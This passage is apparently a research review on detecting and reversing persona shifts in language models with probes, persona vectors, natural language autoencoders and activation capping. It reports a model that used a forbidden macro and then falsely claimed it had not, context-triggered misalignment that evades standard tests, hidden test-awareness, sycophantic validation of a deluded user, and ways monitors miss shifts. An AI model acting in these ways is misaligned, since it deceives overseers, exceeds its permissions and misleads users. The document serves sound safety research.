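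A probe's reading can shift with the persona and correlate with the model's answer even when the direction it reads accounts for little of the persona's effect on that answer. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6% at baseline, and the readings of truth probes shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe placed where the model produces its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, yet its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

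A direction like this can still serve as a warning as long as the reading and the answer change together. It would fail if something else, such as further training, changed the answer without changing the reading. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Persona directions may also have a larger causal effect on behaviour than these truth directions. Removing Nadaf's persona subspace cut misalignment by 36%, a larger reduction than any Ghosh reported, though most of it remained.

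Role-play might also raise a truth probe's scores for false statements in general, whatever the character believes. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies the same question with truth probes. The companion post, *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say*, describes a control that compares false claims the character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Persona vectors need a similar control, with texts that share a villain's subject and vocabulary but not the villain's views.

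### Shifts that a monitor can miss

The standard recipe sometimes doesn't produce the direction a monitor needs. Zeng and colleagues got no evil answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil". The recipe also failed for four of the other 18 general traits they tried in this model, but for none of the 19 they tried in Qwen3-8B. Strong refusal training may therefore make a model both safer and harder to monitor.

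Zeng and colleagues got around the refusals with Amoral-GPT-OSS, a public variant fine-tuned to comply with nearly anything. They extracted a vector from the variant and added it to the original model, whose answers then scored as high as 61.6 out of 100 for evil, though with a standard deviation of 44. The original model therefore probably still has some direction for evil. But they did not compare the vector with random ones of the same size, and steering with a vector does not test whether it can detect a shift. To use this method, a developer would also first have to find or create a less safe version of the model.

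Even when extraction works, a direction built from prompted behaviour may not detect the same behaviour after training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. Persona vectors may have the same weakness, because they too usually come from prompted behaviour. But the seven directions that Nghiem and colleagues built from prompts tracked fine-tuned models well, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of training.

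Misalignment that depends on context is harder still. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats, then asked the models the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o with the Python prompt | GPT-4.1 with the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
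| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the Python prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every training mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful chats did not fully fix models trained on insecure code. They could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

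Nobody has reported internal readings for these models, so we don't know whether a monitor would have detected anything on ordinary prompts. An average over many prompts could hide the change. If three of the 115 neutral prompts that Nghiem and colleagues use resembled the training data, and the reading rose by 20 on those three and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by only about 0.5. A developer could check the largest change as well as the average and, if they know what is in the training data, write some test prompts to resemble it. Nghiem and colleagues say that their evaluation offers no guarantees about deliberately hidden triggers.

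A monitor that reads every live conversation has an advantage with a triggered model, because it also takes a reading when the trigger appears. In the triggered model from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, successful attacks that included the trigger produced high readings on the evil direction, while failed malicious requests without it did not. This only weakly supports persona vectors, because the harmful text in the successful answers could explain part of the difference.

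### When the map is curved

A projection measures distance along a straight line, but Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved surface in activation space. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, from conflict-averse paediatricians to literary characters, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. These averages varied along 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer.

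To measure distance along the surface, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links. A step counted as longer if it went in a direction in which neighbouring personas seldom differ. They then tested whether this distance predicted behaviour better than straight-line distance did. Each test item had a reference persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently, and a measure passed if it placed the similar persona closer to the reference. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along the surface passed 68.2% of the time and straight-line distance 62.1%, against 50% for guessing. In the other two models, the gain was about 5 points.

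An invented example shows how curvature could make a monitor's reading misleading. Suppose personas lay on a circle of radius one, and the monitor's direction ran along the tangent at the Assistant's position. A persona at an angle *θ* from the Assistant around the circle would read sin *θ*. Personas at 60 and 120 degrees would both read 0.87, although one is twice as far from the Assistant along the circle. Beyond 90 degrees, moving further away would lower the reading.

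Real persona space is probably much less curved than this. A gain of 5 or 6 points is modest, and part of it comes from giving different directions different weights, which doesn't require curvature. For Llama, a flat measure with such weights passed 64.3% of the time. Both distances also failed on about a third of the items, even though the researchers had chosen personas that behaved very differently. Xu and colleagues did not test alarms. Their results suggest that a straight-line reading may rank distant and unusual characters poorly, and they found the most isolated positions among fictional characters and rare combinations of traits. A monitor that only has to detect the first moves away from the Assistant would be less affected.

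### A general breakdown of character

For all these failures, we have assumed that the model has moved from one character to another. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

Costa and Vicente tested this with a questionnaire about moral values. A model played each of 100 personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and rated its agreement or a similar judgement on 30 items from 0 to 5. It answered each item ten times per persona, giving 30,000 ratings per model. They compared the original models from four families with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

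A model's susceptibility measures how much the personas differ. To compute it, they averaged each persona's ten ratings of an item, took the standard deviation of these averages across the 100 personas, and then took the mean over all items. Robustness measures how repeatable a persona's answers are. They computed the standard deviation of the ten ratings for every persona and item, and divided one by the mean of these standard deviations.

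| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ratings of 0 or 5 (19% before training) | 73% | 48% |
| Average difference from the original ratings, four families | 2.03 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Average fall in robustness, four families | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o cases with repeated ratings at least 4 points apart | 109 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 |

The second row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It averaged only 0.19 bits among the original models. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code. A personality questionnaire gave similar results in GPT-4o, where susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

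The models had not become worse at everything. None of the four families had a statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and all 300 of GPT-4o's answers were correct when it had to look up numbers in a table under the same response instruction.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B while it read descriptions of 1,000 personas. They computed the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²,

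where each *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the activations along one principal component. If the variance is spread equally over four components, the ratio is 4, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. At the final layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the gap was only about half a percentage point.

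A monitor that tracks the average reading on one direction could miss when personas become more alike. For example, four personas might have readings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on an evil direction before training and all have readings of 4 afterwards. The average is 4 both times, although the model no longer distinguishes the personas along this direction. The participation ratio would miss a change that adds 3 to every reading, because it depends only on how the personas vary around their average. Detecting both kinds of change would require measuring the average and the spread.

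The evidence for collapse has weaknesses. Much of the damage to robustness also occurs after training on secure code, which doesn't make a model broadly malicious. In Qwen3-235B, the only model whose activations Costa and Vicente examined, average coherence on open questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 out of 100 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code, so both kinds of training harmed this model. With harmful medical, financial and sports advice, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors. "Collapse" is also an odd word for higher susceptibility, which means that the personas' average answers became more different. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as a loss of nuance, with characters giving all-or-nothing answers.

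Their most direct argument against a simple switch to a toxic character comes from the models' answers without role-play. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly every moral value, including care and fairness, while original models instructed to play toxic characters rated those two low. A defender of the persona account could reply that a manipulative character would also claim to value fairness, so a questionnaire is a poor way to identify one.

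The monitoring results give the defender a stronger answer. In the test by Nghiem and colleagues, monitoring with even a single evil vector missed few dangerous checkpoints. If harmful training breaks down the model's characters, it usually moves the evil reading as well, at least in small models trained on bad advice. The alarm can therefore be useful even if an operator doesn't know which of the two changes causes the misbehaviour. A breakdown could still explain some of the false alarms and misses, and one direction is a weak basis for a monitor in any case. In the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false answers, the readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved furthest, not the reading for evil.

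Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that would help distinguish the two accounts. A developer would train a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers for each persona. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and stable, that would show that a change of character can occur without a general breakdown, and a persona direction would be the right thing to monitor. If the misalignment disappeared, a monitor would also need to track how well the model keeps its characters apart.

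## Do internal readings add anything to reading the text?

An operator could avoid the weaknesses of persona directions by monitoring only the text. Lu and colleagues used a small text-embedding model to predict, from the latest user message alone, more than half of the variation in where a model's next answer fell on the Assistant Axis. A monitor that reads only the prompt might therefore warn of a shift just as well as one that reads activations, and it would work on closed models.

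For a single fixed model, there is a good reason to expect this. Before the first word of the answer, the activations *h* depend only on the prompt *x* and the weights *W*:

*h* = *f*(*x*, *W*).

If *W* stays the same, any reading of *h* is a function of the prompt, and a text monitor with enough examples and computing power could learn to reproduce it. Activations may still help in practice. The model has already interpreted the prompt, so a small classifier might need fewer examples to learn the pattern from activations than from text.

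The argument fails when further training changes *W*. Nghiem and colleagues run the same 115 prompts at every checkpoint, so a monitor that read only those prompts would give every checkpoint the same score. To tell the checkpoints apart, a text monitor would have to read the model's answers.

### A test that would settle it

To compare the two approaches on live conversations, a researcher could collect messages from distressed users and have a judge label the answers in which the model's character shifted. Every monitor would score the same prompts before the model began its answer. The monitors should include a persona vector, a probe trained on activations, a classifier trained on text embeddings and a language model that reads the prompt. All the trained monitors should learn from the same examples, because otherwise the result might only reflect differences in training data.

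The researcher would set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of safe prompts, then count the shifts each monitor catches on new prompts. The test would need to be fairly large, because with 200 shifts, the difference between catching 50% and 60% of them is only about two standard errors if the two results are independent.

The researcher should also test a monitor that combines the text score with the internal reading. If it catches more shifts than the text score alone at the same false-positive rate, the internal reading is useful even if it does worse by itself. Repeating the tests on a fine-tuned copy of the model, without retraining the monitors, would cover the case where text monitors are likely to do worst.

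Nobody appears to have published such a test for character shifts. The closest evidence comes from monitors that look for dangerous requests.

### Probes against language-model classifiers

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside data sets, mostly of text written by people. The best probes ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but not as well as prompted models with 27 and 70 billion.

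At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider neither good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Probes that read only the last token did consistently badly, which is discouraging for persona monitors that also read at that token.

Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A classifier with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. A linear probe on 5,120 numbers performs about 10,000, or 1.6 million times fewer, and McKenzie and colleagues also put the saving at around a million times. But the saving would hardly matter if the alternative were a small embedding model. One with 300 million parameters would need 600 million operations per token,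 less than half a percent of what a 70-billion-parameter model uses.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Existing kinds of probe did poorly on long prompts after training on short ones. One possible cause is that averaging over many tokens dilutes the signal. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.02 in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens. A persona reading averaged over a long answer could miss a brief shift for the same reason.

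They also tried a cascade, in which a language model checks only the cases where the probe is uncertain. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. None of their techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

A cascade works best when the two monitors miss different attacks. If each misses 20% of attacks independently, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate text classifiers, all set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Errors were more independent between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers.

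This is some of the best evidence that activations add something to reading the text. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining their probe with a 1-billion-parameter language model worked better than either alone, even though the language model was worse than the probe. However, a linear probe also differs from a text classifier in size and training, which could explain part of their independence.

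In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's interpretability team recommends another way to combine the methods. A language model receives the text along with a question about it, and a probe reads the resulting activations. The probe then needs less training data and works well on new cases, but processing the question takes extra computation each time.

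In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a much larger comparison from the company Reflection AI. They trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. They compared it with language models, including Kimi K3, that were prompted with the company's cyber policy. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set.

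| Test cases | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe was much better at locating the harm within a session. Some of that advantage came from flagging more passages of every kind, but the probe also did better at matched false-positive rates of up to 10%. The two methods were nearly equal at deciding whether a session contained any harm. All three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested beat the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

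These results don't isolate the value of activations, because the probe had a million training examples and the language models had only a prompt. The labels also came from a language model that read each passage over several calls. The results therefore show that a probe on activations can approximate careful reading with little compute, but not that activations contain anything a careful reader would miss. In a test of persona monitors, the labels would instead come from the answers that followed, which no monitor could see in advance.

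The probe in this study also did worse on unfamiliar inputs. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, it caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the researchers' own simulated attacks but 72.7% of those from real deployment. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from a new setting improved their probe, and that with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. An operator who can label some cases from their own setting may therefore do better with a probe, while one without such cases may be safer with a large language model.

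Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past the model's safeguards. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most of its alarms came before the model began to answer. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

### Activations turned into sentences

A probe can only look for what its designer trained it to find. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

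‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The autoencoders in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The descriptions still contain many false statements about the text the model was processing. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

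Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

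This case is the closest in the audit to a warning of a sudden shift. But the researchers chose all five conversations because the switch had happened. We don't know how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English, so we can't estimate a false-positive rate.

In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation.

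The audit also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as test-aware if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of conversations were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives figures of 26% for one coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

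Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several changes were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is in a test.

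These findings are stronger evidence for internal readings than the probe comparisons, because the model's text contained no sign of what the descriptions revealed. But the text is sometimes more informative. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, its written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation more often than the descriptions did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

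Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on the tests they used to track description quality. Asking the model being studied afterwards whether it was in a test might work too. They prefer their method partly because the model might not answer honestly, and partly because the question could prompt inferences that the model had not made before.

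In a separate experiment, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents that could read these descriptions succeeded in some runs without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The most revealing descriptions often came from the token that introduces the Assistant's answer. Activations at that token can therefore contain useful information, even though McKenzie and colleagues' last-token probe did poorly.

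The method is far too slow to monitor every conversation. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating 5 million tokens.

### What developers are known to use

The published tests of persona vectors, the Assistant Axis and the "toxic persona" feature are research experiments. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview. In one Mythos training session, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script claiming it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's text never mentioned.

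The Opus 4.6 audit also used directions built much like persona vectors. The researchers took activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracted activations on a matched control prompt. However, these directions represent the model's situation rather than its character.

Several developers use activation probes in live monitoring. Kramár and colleagues' work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed multi-stage monitors that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that also starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further automated investigation before people respond.

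There seems to be no public evidence that any developer uses a persona vector or the Assistant Axis to monitor live conversations. Adding one to a system that already runs probes would not be hard, since each reading takes only one more dot product per token. Choosing a threshold that doesn't produce too many false alarms would be harder.

### Who can use each method

Anyone who can see a conversation can run a text monitor on it, and the same monitor can cover models from several companies. The main obstacle is the extra computing and refusals that monitoring can add. The text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

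Internal readings require access to the model's activations. The developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. A company that rents a closed model through an online interface normally receives only text, as do its users and most outside researchers. A probe also works only on the model it was trained for, so when the model changes, the operator has to collect new activations and recalibrate the probe.

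Running a probe without slowing the model also takes some engineering. When Alfano and colleagues ran theirs on the same four processors as the model, with 64 users at once, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6% but raised the operating cost.

Outsiders can instead run an open model over the same conversation and read that model's activations. Results from He and Jiralerspong suggest that this could work fairly well for shifts caused by the prompt, because an older model's activations predicted a newer model's answers nearly as well as the newer model's own activations did. But a substitute model can't reveal a change in the closed model's weights, so outsiders have to test the closed model's answers to detect a shift caused by further training.

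## Can steering stop a shift while the model is running?

Anyone who can read a model's activations while it runs can usually change them too, and so could push the model back towards the Assistant persona before it computes the next word. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the operator can turn it on for one conversation and off for the next. But it may also change answers that were already fine.

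### The same push at every token

Constant steering adds the same multiple of a direction to the activations at every token:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*.

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces *h*, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the trait.

Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the Assistant Axis at a middle layer while their three models answered harmful role prompts. The models gave significantly fewer harmful answers, mostly without refusing. When a prompt cast Llama as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

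The push is the same whether or not a correction is needed, so a question about a tax return gets as much of it as one about ransomware. If the push raises every projection by 3, a token at 2 moves to 5, but a token at 7 moves to 10, which may be higher than the model ever reaches without steering.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using persona vectors for six traits, and had a judge score the answers for coherence. When they pushed a model towards an extreme trait such as evil, coherence dropped early and steeply. Pushing it away from the trait did less damage, but answers still became less coherent when the push was too strong.

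Izawa and colleagues think steering reduces coherence because of where researchers add the vector. They usually add it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. That total also carries knowledge and other information unrelated to the trait, which the vector can disturb. When Izawa and colleagues steered only three attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, the model showed the trait and lost much less coherence.

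Standard tests can miss this damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths that made the model's ordinary text incoherent. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering barely changed most scores on two knowledge tests but made jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) more likely to succeed.

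Steering also changes behaviours unintentionally. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had a judge score every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical side effect was small (0.20 to 0.25 points), but steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the pattern of side effects depended on whether steering made answers longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer.

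In these models, cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which cosine similarity can't capture. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit more uncertainty, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a steering change carries through the later layers. They correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the large side effects their method flagged.

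### A floor under the projection

Anthropic gives the risk to capabilities as the reason for trying a lighter method, activation capping. It changes an activation only when the projection falls below a floor *τ*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0),

where *v* has length one. Suppose the floor is 5. For a projection of 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and the projection rises to 5. For a projection of 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays as it was. "Capping" is an odd name for a floor, but the same method can impose a ceiling if we replace the minimum with a maximum.

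Suppose an activation has three numbers, with *h* = (2, 7, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection of *h* onto *v* is 2. Adding 3*v* gives (3.8, 7, 3.4), which raises the projection to 5. The 7 doesn't change because capping changes the activation only along *v*.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, so they varied the width and depth of the block. They also tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from the earlier default and role-play answers. The best setting used the 25th percentile in both models, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

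They measured harm on the 1,100 role-based prompts and capability on four tests:

| Test | What it measures | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on these tests, and a few settings raised some scores slightly. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary.

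Even with the larger reduction, a little over 40% of the harmful answers remained. A 60% cut from the original rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would leave 26% to 35%, still far above the rates without a persona prompt. Capping therefore makes this attack less reliable, but an attacker who can try several prompts would still soon succeed.

Lu and colleagues also chose the steering setting using the same prompts and tests on which they reported its results, and the best of many settings tends to look a little better than it is. This hardly affects the reduction in harm, because with 1,100 prompts the standard error of a 30% rate is only about 1.4 percentage points. The finding that steering didn't reduce capability is less certain, because it rests on small changes in four scores, one of them from only 171 problems. All the harmful prompts came from one collection, so the reduction in harm may not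 hold for other kinds of attack.

It is also unclear how often capping interferes with ordinary answers. Anthropic describes it as acting only outside the normal range, but Lu and colleagues report that the chosen floor is close to the default Assistant's average projection. A floor there would raise many activations in normal answers, though usually not by much. It is also puzzling that this floor is the 25th percentile of the samples. Nearly all the samples came from role prompts, and the default Assistant sits near one end of the axis, so its average should be well above the 25th percentile unless percentiles are counted from the Assistant's end.

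### The same conversation with and without capping

Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages to a capped model. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered something new about AI consciousness. Without the cap, Qwen hedged at first, but as the user pushed back, the model's projection fell and it began to agree. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and later called the user a pioneer. The capped model stayed measured about consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

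The replay kept the user's messages fixed, so it can't show how a real person would have reacted to the calmer answers. The researchers also picked conversations that had already gone badly, so a second run without capping might sometimes have gone better too.

Capping doesn't necessarily stop the model from playing a character. In the conversation where the user's first message made Qwen an insider-trading broker, the capped model still accepted the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for something harmful. Its projection also no longer dropped at the start of the conversation. This must have been because the model wrote different text, since the researchers took their readings at the middle layer and capped only later layers. In this kind of model, later layers can affect earlier ones only through the words the model writes.

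A capped model may end up in the partial role-play that Lu and colleagues saw when they first mapped the roles, with some of the character's manner and much of the Assistant's judgement. *Many Are My Names* offers some support for this, reporting that features that push a model between answering as an assistant and telling a story also moved it along a scale between the Assistant and role-played characters. Keeping the role without the harm is close to what an operator would want for a game or a novel. But none of the four capability tests measures fiction or role-play, where a floor on the Assistant Axis seems most likely to make the writing worse.

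### Costs that the four tests could miss

Capping belongs to a broader family of methods in which the strength of the push depends on the activation. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, studied a version with the formula

*h* ← *h* + *α* · max(*w* · *h* + *b*, 0) · *v*.

Setting *α* = 1, *w* = −*v* and *b* = *τ* gives activation capping. In the general form, *w*, *b* and *v* are learned in training, so the direction used to determine when to act (*w*) can differ from the direction of the push (*v*).

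Lowet and Kurzeja trained these steers on stories and advice that followed the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then subtracted the effect of a second steer trained on similar documents without the ethical content, and did the same with small LoRA adapters. In Qwen3.5-4B, these combined methods raised the rate at which the model resisted attacks spread over several turns by about 30 percentage points.

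The methods also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and do worse at coding and using tools. Its scores on knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Lu and colleagues also tested knowledge and mathematics, but not coding, tool use or refusals of harmless requests. Capping might avoid these problems, since it is a different and simpler intervention, but their published tests would not have detected them.

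*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also supports varying the steering strength. It compares constant steering with steering that varies by token, at equal coherence, and gives higher scores when more of the intended trait appears. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best constant method scored 89.0 and the best token-dependent one 99.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 74.8 and 87.2. These experiments added traits to models that were behaving normally, so they measure how well steering controls a model more than how well it reverses a shift.

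No published study appears to have tested activation capping on a frontier model or a reasoning model. Lu and colleagues tested neither, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Lowet and Kurzeja left thinking on for their mathematics test and found little loss in performance, but they used a small model and a different kind of steering.

Reasoning could also change how well steering works. When Zeng and colleagues added an evil vector to the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, the model still refused some requests. In those cases, its written reasoning moved towards harmful content at first, then identified the problem and changed direction. If a model were already reasoning in a harmful character, its reasoning might counteract steering towards helpful behaviour in the same way.

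Operators can also use a simpler method that doesn't require access to activations. Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder of the model's intended manner into long coding sessions, and all 23 models then sounded more like the Assistant. The reminder seems to reset tone in general, since it also helped models that had hardly drifted. The study did not test whether it prevents harmful answers.

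The position of safety instructions in a prompt probably affects how well they work. Lowet and Kurzeja put them at the start, then added increasing amounts of unrelated text before the attack. The instructions became less effective, and eventually the model did worse than with no instructions. Steering at every token kept working. A reminder placed close to the latest message might avoid the problem, so a fair test of capping should include one.

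### Removing a persona that training put there

In all these tests, the conversation caused the shift, and the model's weights were unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning is harder to counter with steering because the changed weights can produce the bad character again at every token.

Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace from a misaligned model as it wrote, which cut misaligned answers by only 36%, was a test of this kind. If the directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ span the subspace and are at right angles to one another, the operation is

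*h* ← *h* − Σ (*h* · *b*ᵢ)*b*ᵢ,

which sets the projection along each of them to zero. With a 36% cut, if 28 of every 100 answers were misaligned before, about 18 still would be. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no real difference. The same operation throughout fine-tuning had kept the misalignment from forming at all, so the model seems to need this subspace more to learn the bad character than to express it afterwards.

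Nadaf can't tell whether the model also expresses the character through other directions or the removal is too weak. The removal acted at three layers, and the layers in between could partly rebuild what it took out.

Some evidence suggests that more than one direction can make a model misaligned. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a misalignment direction from a misaligned model's answers. According to their post of the same title, a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, learned a direction almost at right angles to that one (cosine similarity 0.04) and still made the model misaligned. The two directions seem to have similar effects in later layers, but removing one at an early layer could leave the other in place.

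The choice of subspace may also matter. Nadaf took it from the model before any harmful training. Soligo and colleagues took theirs from an already misaligned model and used it to reduce misalignment in other fine-tuned copies, including some trained on different data or with larger adapters. A direction found after the shift may match the shift better, but to use one as a defence, a developer would first need a misaligned copy of the model.

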